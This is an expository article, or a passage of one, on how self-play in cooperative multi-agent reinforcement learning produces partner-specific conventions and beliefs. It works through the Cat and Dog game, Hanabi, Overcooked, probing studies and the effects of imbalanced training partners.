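# Specialised Beliefs About Partners in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

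## What does it mean for an agent to hold a belief about its partner?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents act in the same environment and share one reward. Each agent's best action then depends on what the others do, so training fits an agent to its partners as well as to the task. The agent learns to interpret its partners' moves in a particular way and to expect particular replies. A *specialised belief* is an expectation of this kind that is accurate for the partners an agent trained with but wrong, or far too confident, for others.

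The phrase is not standard. Most papers describe the same problem in terms of behaviour. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) refers to "highly specialized conventions", *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that have "overfit to their respective conventions", and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) still refers to "highly specialised yet arbitrary conventions". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the language of belief when it blames "fragile assumptions about other agents' actions". One advantage of talking about beliefs is that a single agent can have a wrong expectation even when its partner follows no convention, whereas a convention takes two players.

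### One reward, several points of view

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent gets its own partial observation of the environment's state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and all the agents' actions, and all agents receive the same reward.

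Agent i chooses its actions based on its action-observation history τⁱ, which records everything it has seen and done so far. Its policy πⁱ(a | τⁱ) gives the probability of each action a after that history. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent, and J is the average total reward it earns per episode.

Self-play trains a joint policy as a unit. One learning process controls every seat and pushes J(π¹, π²) upwards. The same word serves for the test in which an agent plays with the partners it learned alongside. Cross-play, by contrast, seats agents from separate training runs together. For two runs A and B of a two-player game, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, average over both seatings:

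½ [ J(A¹, B²) + J(B¹, A²) ]

Here A¹ is the policy that run A learned for the first seat. If the runs share an algorithm and differ only in their random seed, the result is inter-seed cross-play, which most papers report. Chirra and colleagues call a high score necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm whose own runs cannot play together is unlikely to play well with an unfamiliar partner, but one with a high score may still fail with partners built differently.

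Cross-play scores fall mainly where partners rely on a convention, a shared way of acting or interpreting actions that works only because both sides follow it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *The Hanabi Challenge* that a convention also gives meaning to silence. If partners always signal in a certain situation, the absence of a signal rules that situation out.

Two research programmes study cooperation with strangers, and they differ in what an agent can expect of its partner. In zero-shot coordination, as defined by Hu and colleagues in the Other-Play paper, separate designers may agree on a learning rule in advance but not on the policies it produces. Their agents then meet with no time to adjust, and each can assume that the other was also built for meeting strangers. Ad hoc teamwork allows a wider range of partners. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho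 and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change its teammates' policies, and everyone shares a common objective, though teammates may have other aims that do not conflict with it. The survey classes zero-shot coordination as the special case in which all rewards are identical.

The distinction between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork has shifted. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that zero-shot coordination originally required the unseen partner to come from the same training algorithm, and that later work admitted partners trained by other methods and even humans. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) keeps to the narrower problem and treats ad hoc teamwork as the natural next step. An agent has some grounds for expecting its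 partner to reason as it does when both come from the same training algorithm, but much weaker grounds when it may meet any partner.

### Three things called belief

Muglich and colleagues define an agent's belief as p(τ | τⁱ), the probability of each possible full course of the game, including the hidden parts, given what agent i has seen. This is a posterior over hidden facts. In a card game, those facts are which cards are in the agent's own hand, and turning the cards over would reveal them.

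A prior over partners assigns probabilities to the policies a partner might be following, before the partner has moved. In the common approach that Mirsky and colleagues describe, the designer supplies or learns a set of "types", each a complete rule for choosing actions. The agent then reweights the types as it watches its partner, giving more weight to those that made the observed moves more likely. Many experiments start from equal weights. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) suggests that so few researchers had worried about this choice because weights can change so quickly after a few observations that the starting point may seem not to matter. This reasoning applies only to games long enough to provide those observations.

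The prior can also be set by the training procedure. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) draws new partners from the prior at the start of each training game, so an agent's prior is in effect the mix of partners it trains with. On that reading, plain self-play also has a prior, which puts all its weight on one partner.

Most trained agents contain no explicit probabilities of either sort. They have network weights, which stay fixed after training, and often a recurrent memory, a set of numbers that the network updates at every step. The agent's expectations about its partner are implicit in how the weights and memory turn observations into actions. Saying that the agent holds a belief is shorthand for saying that it acts as it would if it held certain probabilities.

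### The partner's policy inside the update

Suppose the partner acts and agent i then receives an observation. Bayes' rule gives the new posterior, in the form that Muglich and colleagues use:

bₜ ∝ bₜ₋₁ × π_partner(action | history) × p(observation | history, action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one computes the product for every possible history and rescales the results to sum to 1. The old belief is bₜ₋₁. The observation factor is the probability, under the rules of the game, that the agent would see what it saw if a given history were the true one. The policy factor is the probability that the partner would have acted as it did under that history, so the partner's choice gives the agent information about which history is true. For example, if the partner would give a certain hint when a card is playable and would otherwise keep quiet, the hint raises the probability that the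 card is playable.

The update is correct only if the policy factor comes from the partner's real policy. An agent that has met only its training partners will in effect use their policy. The update can still be computed with the wrong policy, but it produces a wrong belief about the world, for example about the cards, even though the mistaken assumption was about the player. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the assumed policy as a subscript, B_π(τ | τⁱ). They point out that the value of continuing from a given τⁱ is undefined until one specifies which policy led up to it. Dropping the policy factor leaves what they call a grounded belief, which uses only the rules and direct observations and is the starting point for some training methods.

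An agent that is unsure of its partner can run the same update over pairs of a possible history and a possible partner policy, using its prior over partners to set the starting weights. So although the posterior over hidden facts and the prior over partners are different objects, the agent cannot compute the first without the second.

### Cat and Dog

Hu and colleagues introduced a game small enough to work through by hand, and Hayler and colleagues later used it to test language models. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. Bob sits behind a wall and cannot see it. Alice moves once. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, both without penalty; she can remove the wall, which subtracts 5 from the pair's reward; or she can quit, which ends the game with a reward of 1. If she does not quit, Bob moves once: he can name the animal, for a reward of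 +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quit for 0.5.

Alice can turn the lamp on for a cat and leave it off for a dog, or do the reverse. Both conventions earn the full 10, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

Suppose the light comes on, and Bob had previously given each animal a probability of ½. If he is sure that "light on" means cat, the policy factor is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The products are ½ × 1 and ½ × 0, so his posterior for a cat is 1. He names the cat and expects 10. If this Alice learned the opposite code, the animal is a dog and the pair lose 10. Bob applied Bayes' rule correctly, but his one mistake, about Alice's code, made him certain of the wrong animal.

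Now suppose Bob assigns probability ½ to each convention. The probability of a lit lamp is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ for a cat and ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½ for a dog. Because the policy factor is the same for both animals, it cancels in the rescaling, and the posterior equals the prior. A guess is therefore worth 0 on average, so Bob does better to quit and take the 0.5.

| What Bob assumes about Alice | His probability of a cat once the light is on | His best move | Reward if Alice means "cat" | Reward if Alice means "dog" |
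|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly "on means cat" | 1 | Guess cat | +10 | −10 |
| Each convention one half | ½ | Quit | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Certainly "on means dog" | 0 | Guess dog | −10 | +10 |

More generally, suppose both animals are equally likely and Bob gives probability q to "on means cat". After he sees the light on, his posterior probability for a cat is also q, so his belief about the animal depends only on his belief about Alice. Seeing the light doesn't help him revise q, because the lamp is equally likely to be on under either convention. To learn which convention Alice uses, he would have to see the light and the animal together.

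If Alice removes the wall instead, Bob sees the animal, so the observation factor is 1 for the animal he sees and 0 for the alternative, whatever he assumed about the light. The pair finish with 10 − 5 = 5. Hayler and colleagues treat this as the best play for partners who share no convention, though whether Alice will remove the wall depends on how sure she is that Bob would read her light correctly.

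If Bob is certain that Alice only uses the lamp, then a missing wall has probability zero under his assumptions. Both products are then zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer even though Bob can see the cat. A trained network in the same position still produces an action, but its training may not have made that action sensible.

### What a network stores instead

Exact updating requires the partner's true policy and a sum over every possible history, which is infeasible in large games. Muglich and colleagues explain that the common substitute is a recurrent network that takes in the history and learns from reward alone what to keep in memory. They doubt that this yields good posteriors, because the reward signal is often too weak for the network to learn a rich representation of what is hidden, and they cite earlier experiments that found this.

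An agent's memory can nonetheless come to hold information about its partner. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents in the cooking game Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. The agents received rewards for soup but no instruction to model their partners. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to read a partner's speed from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner, as we would expect if the agent were forming a belief about the partner's speed.

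How much it rose depended on training. The probes did best on agents that had trained with many partners and could also direct each partner to one task or the other. Agents that met the same range of partners but could not direct them stored much less information, even less than agents that had trained with a single partner. Agents evidently needed a use for the information as well as a variety of partners. A probe shows only that information is present in memory, but here the agents' behaviour suggests they also used it, since those trained with varied partners more often sent each new partner to the task it was faster at. The results cover one game and one simple trait, speed. An agent can see how fast its partner is, but a convention, as with Bob's lamp, can stay ambiguous however closely the agent watches the signal.

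A network can also fail with a new partner without holding a mistaken belief about conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the Button Game, a variant of Cat and Dog in which Alice presses one of N buttons and one of 2N bulbs lights up. The bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can identify the animal without any prior agreement with Alice. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that its own Alice tended to light and had rarely seen the others lit. A Bob trained as the best response to an Alice who presses buttons at random scored perfectly in every pairing. A low cross-play score alone doesn't distinguish this failure from the one in Cat and Dog, where Bob misreads a signal.

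### Hanabi and Overcooked

Two larger games supply much of the evidence on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Bard and colleagues proposed the first, the card game Hanabi, as a research benchmark. Two to five players hold cards that everyone except the holder can see. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. Together the players try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of the following:

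- gives a hint, which names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one partner's hand, at the cost of one of eight shared tokens;
- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

Each card on the stacks scores a point, for a maximum of 25. A team that loses all three lives scores zero, although some papers count the cards it had placed before failing, which raises their reported averages.

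Players have too few hints to tell each other everything. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 in a game, while each of the 25 cards it wants to play has both a colour and a rank. Good players therefore read more into a hint than its literal meaning. A player who learns only that one card is red may conclude that it is playable, since their partner had little other reason to mention it. That conclusion depends entirely on the policy factor. This dependence also allows pairs to use private codes. Muglich and colleagues give the example of one pair that uses a "green" hint to mean also that the receiver's rightmost card is playable, and another pair that uses "yellow" for the same purpose. The two pairs play equally well, but a player swapped between them would misread the hints.

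*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) adapts the video game Overcooked into an environment where two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, for a shared reward of 20. Test episodes last 400 steps. The five layouts make different demands. In Cramped Room, the cooks mostly have to avoid bumping into each other, and in Coordination Ring, they must get past each other to move between corners. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed to do a different job. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can finish a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is faster than carrying them around it.

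Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the original game has no hidden cards or animals to form a posterior about. An agent only needs to form an expectation of what its partner will do next. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where the best plan is for the human to add an onion to a pot while the agent fetches a dish for a finished soup, but the human goes for a dish instead. An agent that expects optimal play keeps walking towards the dishes, and nobody fills the pot. They also use two small game trees to show why such errors hurt more in cooperation than in competition. An agent that plans for the worst against an opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent blunders, while an agent that counts on a partner's best move expects 8 and gets 1 when the partner blunders.

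Later versions of the game do hide information. Gessler and colleagues limited how far each cook can see and gave some information to only one of them. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, contrast this with Hanabi, where the rules fix what is secret and every action stays visible. In a kitchen with a narrow field of view, the partner can walk out of sight. They therefore train a separate module to estimate where the partner is and what it is likely to do. A standard recurrent agent would rely on its general-purpose memory for both. The module learns from the logged movements of training partners, so its estimate of where an unfamiliar partner has gone depends on where those partners tended to go.

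## How does training together narrow what an agent expects?

In Cat and Dog, the payoffs favour neither light code, yet agents that train together reliably settle on one. Hu and colleagues' paper on off-belief learning attributes this to each agent adapting to its partner's random biases. The game is small enough to follow this process numerically.

### From a chance habit to a code

For now, we leave out the wall and the options to quit, so Alice can only set the light and Bob can only guess. Both start as networks with random weights, so at first they act nearly at random, but their odds are almost never exactly even.

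1. Suppose Alice happens to turn the light on for 55% of cats and 45% of dogs. This is not yet a signal, because Bob does not respond to it.
2. The habit carries a little information all the same. When the light is on, the animal is a cat 55% of the time, so guessing "cat" earns 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 on average, and guessing "dog" loses 1. Over many games, Bob becomes more likely to say "cat" when the light is on and "dog" when it is off.
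3. Now Alice's habit affects the reward. Once Bob follows this reading 60% of the time, turning the light on for a cat earns 2 on average and leaving it off loses 2. Training therefore strengthens the habit.
4. A stronger habit makes the light more informative, so Bob gains more by reading it, and Alice in turn gains more by using it. This continues until the light is on for every cat and off for every dog.

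In the general case, Alice turns the light on with probability ½ + a for a cat and ½ − a for a dog, and Bob guesses "cat" with probability ½ + b when the light is on and ½ − b when it is off. Multiplying out the cases gives an average reward of 40ab. Raising a increases the reward at a rate of 40b, and raising b increases it at a rate of 40a, so the pressure on each agent to commit depends on how far the other has already committed. If a and b are both zero, neither agent has a reason to change, but a small bias in either one is enough to start the process. If a and b have opposite signs, each bias at first pushes the other towards zero, and with equal learning rates the smaller one then changes sign to match the larger. The reward reaches its maximum of 10 at the two codes, a = b = ½ and a = b = −½.

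By the end, Bob interprets the light exactly as this particular Alice uses it. He also no longer sees any evidence against that reading in their games, because she no longer turns the light on for a dog.

In longer games, players can build further conventions on top of the first. In an example Hu and colleagues give from Hanabi, two players already treat a certain hint as meaning "this card is playable". If a player receives the hint and does *not* play the card, that is surprising, and the pair can come to use the surprise to signal a more urgent action. The second convention makes sense only to a player who knows the first, so a newcomer who misreads the hint will also misread the refusal. Hu and colleagues call the number of such layers "cognitive depth". Self-play puts no limit on this depth, but in the experiments they cite, people usually reason only a few levels deep.

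### When is it worth relying on the light?

Now put the wall back. Let p be the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends. If Bob guesses, signalling earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall always earns 5 if Bob names the animal he sees, so signalling is better only if p is above 0.75.

The options to quit change this only a little. In the payoffs that Hayler and colleagues use, Bob can quit for 0.5, so he should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure of the animal. Quitting limits the damage of an unclear signal, but 0.5 is still far less than 5. If Bob quits one time in five, the break-even value of p rises to about 0.81. Alice can also quit for 1, which beats signalling when p is below 0.55 but never beats removing the wall if Bob reliably uses what he sees.

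In self-play, p equals ½ + b in the notation above, and training drives it towards 1. Alice is right to signal to the Bob she trained with, since signalling earns nearly 10 and the wall would earn 5. But she goes wrong if she assumes the same p for a Bob from another run. If half of all runs settle on each code, the true value is 0.5 and signalling earns 0 on average. Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs in self-play, and every Alice learned to act as though p were above 0.75. When they paired every Alice with every Bob, about half the combinations earned +10 and the others −10.

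Training can miss the safe choice, removing the wall, because it is safe only once Bob has learned to name the animal in front of him. While he still guesses at random, removing the wall earns −5 on average and using the light earns 0. Bob can practise naming visible animals only when Alice removes the wall, and her early experience discourages her from doing so. By the time he can name them reliably, using the light may already earn more than 5 on average.

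### Why another seed gives another answer

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) explains the incompatibility through the symmetries of a game. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping "cat" and "dog" throughout. This swap turns one light code into the other, so both earn the same reward. Which one the agents learn depends on their initial weights and on chance in the early games, both of which depend on the random seed.

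The same problem can arise without hidden information. In another of their examples, two players choose one of three actions at the same time. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either player chooses the third, they earn 1. The best self-play policies use the first or the second action and score 2. When such policies are paired at random from a large population, they average 0, which is less than the 1 they would earn if everyone chose the third action.

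However, symmetry does not explain every arbitrary convention. Hu and colleagues point out that agents can also settle on conventions that differ by more than a relabelling of the game.

If small early biases start the process, then preventing agents from committing to them should prevent the incompatibility. Forkel and colleagues provide a test of this by varying the *entropy bonus*, an extra term in training that favours keeping action probabilities spread out. In the two-number version of Cat and Dog, the bonus pulls a and b back towards zero. A little algebra shows that once its weight exceeds 10, this pull outweighs the feedback between the agents and small biases die out. The full game behaves similarly. In Forkel and colleagues' version, removing the wall carries a penalty of 3 and Bob's option to quit gives a reward of 1. At weights of about 8 and above, agents from different seeds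 all removed the wall and were fully compatible. At slightly lower weights, Alice already preferred to remove the wall, but Bob still interpreted the light according to a private signal that his Alice no longer favoured.

In any Dec-POMDP, training with a large enough weight on the bonus provably leads to the same joint policy from every starting point. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy stored as a table, which are not possible in large games, but the experiments are consistent with it. In two-player Hanabi, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 left self-play scores at about 24.5 and lifted inter-seed cross-play from 15.45 to 24.45, so the incompatible conventions had added almost nothing to the self-play score. Because the bonus acts throughout training, these experiments don't show that the first few games are what matters.

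Training with a new seed does not guarantee a new convention. *PopGen* (2026) studies self-play in Point-Mass Rendezvous, a game with four landmarks, using five sets of four seeds. Each policy committed to a single landmark, and a set of four policies covered 2.8 landmarks on average. In one set, all four policies chose the same landmark. *PopGen* describes this as collapse to a few conventions, but four policies choosing independently and uniformly at random would cover about 2.7 landmarks on average, so the observed average is also close to what chance would give. In either case, a small set of seeds can look compatible by luck.

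In richer games, separate runs tend to agree on some things and differ on others. *ConventionPlay* (2026) finds that policies form clusters and work together only within their own cluster. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) sorts agents' card plays by context, such as the hints that preceded them, and compares five seeds. The seeds largely agreed in the common categories. The widest differences were all in categories that made up less than 1% of plays; in one of these, the measured strength of the convention ranged from 13.9 to 44.8 percentage points. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they stacked several levels of off-belief learning in Cat and Dog. In theory every run should reach the same policy, but some situations were so rare that the runs diverged at the higher levels.

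Training in varied environments does not necessarily prevent agents from developing different preferences. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained eight Overcooked agents in self-play, each on a wide range of computer-generated kitchens. When they placed these agents in the bottom left corner of the Coordination Ring kitchen, holding an onion, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

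In at least one case, seeds stayed compatible and the stated reason was not a large entropy bonus. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) trains driving agents in self-play and pairs five seeds with one another in each setting. The paper attributes their compatibility to starting from a policy that imitates human drivers and penalising large departures from it during training. This fits the account above, because if every seed starts with the same sizeable bias, the feedback should amplify the same habit each time. Compatibility between these seeds is therefore little evidence of compatibility with a partner who has other driving habits.

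### Has the agent modelled its partner, or only fitted a habit?

A network could map a lit lamp to the word "cat" without representing Alice. Researchers have been trying for some years to distinguish this kind of mapping from a model of the partner.

In an early study, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each agent could see where the landmarks and the other agents were. After 100,000 training episodes, each agent had a favourite landmark. In one run, in episodes where the team covered all three landmarks, agent 3 took landmark 3 99% of the time, while agents 1 and 2 mostly took landmarks 1 and 2.

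The researchers then replaced two of the agents with what they called "Sheldon" agents, which always go straight to a fixed spot. That left one landmark for the trained agent:

| Landmark left free | Success with agent 1 | Success with agent 2 | Success with agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

For comparison, the three trained agents together covered every landmark in 48% of episodes. A trained agent could do better than this beside two predictable strangers when a convenient landmark was free, but it nearly always failed when the wrong one was free, even though it could see which landmark was empty. One can say that agent 3 expected its partners to leave landmark 3 alone, or that it had simply learned to go there. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour when the agent is with its training partners.

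Matiisen and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict, from one agent's internal activations, which landmark another agent would end up covering. On the agents with favourites, the probe could score highly by giving the same answer every time, because agent 3 nearly always went to landmark 3. To get a meaningful test, they trained new agents whose order was shuffled in every episode, so that no agent could rely on a particular partner having a particular favourite. The probe then reached 50–70% accuracy from the first hidden layer, against 33% for chance. It did worse from the raw observations and from the second hidden layer, so the first layer had evidently made information about the partners' destinations easier to extract. However, these agents were trained in a way meant to prevent the specialisation found in the first experiment.

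#### Agents that stop looking

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) built the Prediction Game, which seems to require agents to model their partners. Each of four agents sees its two neighbours' previous actions, then chooses an action and predicts what the others will do. The group earns a shared reward for accurate predictions. The researchers trained agents with and without recurrent memory, as well as "blind" versions that received no observations, not even of their own past actions.

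All four kinds of agent, including the blind ones, learned to score well. Each agent kept to a few fixed patterns of action, which made it easy to predict. The agents that could see had learned to ignore what they saw. The researchers measured mutual information, which is how much you can learn about one variable from knowing another, and found that it was low both between these agents' observations and actions and between their memory and actions.

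Next, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones that cycled through the available actions:

| Kind of agent | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Memoryless | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Memoryless, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Scores roughly halved with new partners. Agents that could watch these partners did about as well with them as agents that could not, which is more informative than the size of the drop.

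The networks proved capable of more when Tessera and colleagues trained fresh agents from the start alongside two fixed partners. Each partner began every episode at a random point in its cycle. The agents could not rely on a prior arrangement, because the partners did not adapt and their starting points could not be known in advance. Recurrent agents learned to identify the cycle and predict it, and their actions now depended much more on observations and memory. Memoryless agents did worse, and blind ones failed.

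The Prediction Game makes the shortcut unusually easy. An agent's action matters only because others have to predict it, so a team loses nothing by doing the same thing every time. In Hanabi, a player cannot ignore the hints and still score, and Tessera and colleagues found that Hanabi agents rely heavily on their observations. But agents without memory scored almost as well in self-play as agents with it, which suggests that ordinary self-play tests do not require a player to build up a picture of its partner over the game. Forkel and colleagues found that memoryless agents needed a much larger entropy bonus before different seeds became compatible. The researchers took this as a sign that agents limited to the latest observation must rely on very specialised conventions.

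#### When a model of the partner is worth having

The recurrent Overcooked agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues seem at first to contradict this, since their memories did come to hold information about how fast a partner was at each job. The two results fit together if we ask what such information is worth. Let z stand for the kind of partner and Q(a, z) for the expected reward of choosing a with that partner. Knowing z is worth

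V = E_z[ maxₐ Q(a, z) ] − maxₐ E_z[ Q(a, z) ]

The first term is what the agent could earn if it always knew its partner, and the second is what it earns from the best single choice for all partners. E_z is the average over partners. V is zero when there is only one kind of partner, or when partners vary but the same choice is best with all of them.

Plain self-play is the first case. The second matches the agents in Mon-Williams and colleagues' study that met many partners but could not direct them. Those agents' memories held little about their partners. The study's appendix reports a similar result. The researchers carefully chose an interval of a few time steps between the main agent's actions. When they let it act more often, it learned a policy that did not depend on the partner at all, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

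Agents kept this information up to date where it was useful. In one experiment, agents trained with partners whose speeds could change partway through an episode. The researchers tested them in 600-step episodes, and at step 300 replaced a partner who prepared ingredients quickly with one who served quickly. Soup production recovered after the swap. The agents moved the new partner mostly to serving, and their memory states came to resemble those from episodes spent entirely with that kind of partner. In another experiment, agents received information only about their own square and what they were holding. Those trained with varied partners still delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. In the experiments with directed partners, the researchers kept the best of five training runs for each kitchen, so those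 results show what such agents can learn but not how often they learn it.

A high V isn't enough if the agent has no evidence about its partner. In Cat and Dog, an Alice who faced both kinds of Bob would earn 10 if she knew his code and 5 if she did not, so V is 5. But she moves only once, before Bob has done anything, so she cannot learn his code.

Zhang and colleagues have the most recent evidence that partner information can reach an agent's decisions. They trained a new agent with frozen copies of their self-play agents, saved early, midway and late in training. They also trained the new agent to predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on the partner's actions. In an example agent, a linear probe identified the partner's training stage with above-chance accuracy, which improved as the episode went on. The same test found no such pattern in an agent trained only in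 self-play across varied kitchens. The two agents differed in both their partners and the added prediction task, so the comparison does not show which produced the effect.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether an agent's choice of action depended on its partner. Using 8,000 episodes with each of three kinds of partner, they compared the agent's actions in situations it had met more than ten times with all three. In all five standard kitchens, every agent's actions depended on the partner more than they did when the researchers shuffled the partner labels. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the upper pot held two onions and the right-hand pot held one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to drop its onion in the nearby right-hand pot, which it could expect the partner to fill. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the upper pot and complete that soup itself.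 Zhang and colleagues caution that the agent represents general skill, not a particular partner's intentions. An agent could therefore recognise that a partner is skilled without knowing whether that partner circles clockwise.

An older result suggests why these agents' added prediction task may matter. In *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Moreno, Hughes and colleagues (2021) compared agents that learned from reward alone with agents of the same design that also learned to predict hidden facts about the game. The agents played a competitive version of rock-paper-scissors in which players move around collecting items. The agents that predicted hidden facts won more reward, and because both groups had the same design, network size doesn't explain the difference. The choice of prediction target also mattered, since agents that learned to predict an opponent's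 actions and observations did poorly.

### What a probe can show about belief

A linear probe succeeds when it can recover the researchers' chosen label from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Researchers can repeat the test at different points in an episode to see when the information appears, and compare agents to see which kinds of training produce it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may encode the information in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

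Even when a probe succeeds, several explanations remain possible. The probe may be giving a constant answer, as happened with the landmark favourites. It may also be picking up something that correlates with the label. For instance, a fast partner leaves fuller pots, so a probe could estimate the partner's speed from a memory that tracks only the pots. Matiisen and colleagues guarded against part of this by running the same probe on the raw observations. Mon-Williams and colleagues used random data as their baseline, which rules out chance but not the possibility that the probe relies on the pots. They also tested their probes on new episodes with the same combinations of partner speeds as in the probes' training data, so the accuracy figures do not measure how well the probes would work on other combinations.

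The labels also limit the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues applied their three-way probe to agents playing with people, and it assigned each person to the early, middle or late group. Encouragingly, those in the late group reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. But the probe must choose one of the three groups even for a person who plays well in a way that none of the training partners did. A probe's accuracy also does not measure the agent's own confidence. In Cat and Dog, a probe might recover "cat" perfectly from Bob's activations whenever his own Alice turns on the light, but this would not show how he interprets the light when another Alice uses the opposite code. Testing that requires changing the partner and observing what Bob does, as Matiisen and colleagues did with the Sheldon agents.

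Changing a agent's memory would test more directly whether the agent uses what a probe finds there. If a recurrent agent began an episode with the memory it had built up alongside a slow partner, and then treated a fast partner as slow, that would be good evidence that the memory works as a belief about the partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a gentler version as future work, in which an agent starts with its final memory from an earlier episode, to see whether it adapts faster when it meets the same partner again.

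## What do imbalanced and scarce training samples add?

The feedback between training partners would narrow an agent's expectations even if the agent could train forever. Agents also learn from a limited and uneven sample of games, which can narrow their expectations further. With *partner imbalance*, some kinds of partner are more common in training, or easier to score with, and they dominate the average reward that the agent maximises. With *situation imbalance*, the same few histories keep recurring in joint play, so the agent gets little practice with others. *Scarcity* means that training contains too few examples of some kind of partner or situation to learn from, or none, in which case reweighting the games does not help.

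### Nine partners to one

Take Cat and Dog without the wall or the options to quit, and let Bob train with ten Alices. Nine use convention A, where a lit lamp means a cat, and one uses convention B, the reverse. Bob meets each Alice equally often and cannot tell them apart. If he always assumes A, he earns on average

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8

points a round. He can do no better with these partners, and his belief is accurate for them: when the lamp is lit, the animal really is a cat 90% of the time. But if he moves to a population where A and B are equally common, the same policy earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

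Now suppose that each game has several rounds with the same Alice, and that Bob sees the animal at the end of each round. One round is enough to reveal her code, so a Bob who used this evidence would earn 10 in every later round. However, training gives him little reason to learn this. Let y be the probability that he switches to convention B after seeing evidence for it, and assume he reads the other nine Alices correctly. His average reward in a later round is

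0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × [10y − 10(1 − y)] = 8 + 2y

Always switching therefore earns only 2 points a round more than never switching. If A and B were equally common in training, it would earn 10 more. The value V of knowing the partner is 20r here, where r is the share of the rarer convention, so with one B partner in a hundred, V is 0.2.

In a neural network, the pressure to learn about B can be weaker still. Policy networks usually compute a score for each option and convert the scores into probabilities. With two options, a small change in the score changes y by y(1 − y) times as much. The pressure on the score is therefore 2 × ½ × ½ = 0.5 when y is ½, but only about 0.02 if early training has made Bob so sure of A that y is 0.01. A network may also treat all evidence alike at first, so that any change in its response to the lamp affects its play with all ten partners. The nine A partners then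 create a pressure of 0.9 × 20 = 18 towards A, against 0.1 × 20 = 2 towards B from the B partner.

This may be one reason why a single best response trained against a whole pool may settle into a static, generalist policy that does not fully adapt to new partners, a problem noted in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026).

A small pool may also miss B entirely. If one in ten of the available partners uses B, a random draw of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including none that use B. In that case, y has no effect on the training reward, and Bob's response to evidence for B is whatever the network happens to produce.

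### Giving difficult partners more games

Training usually draws partners uniformly from the pool. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) argue in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* that this can favour easy partners. Uniform sampling maximises the average return over the pool, which an agent can raise by exploiting partners who yield high returns and ignoring difficult ones.

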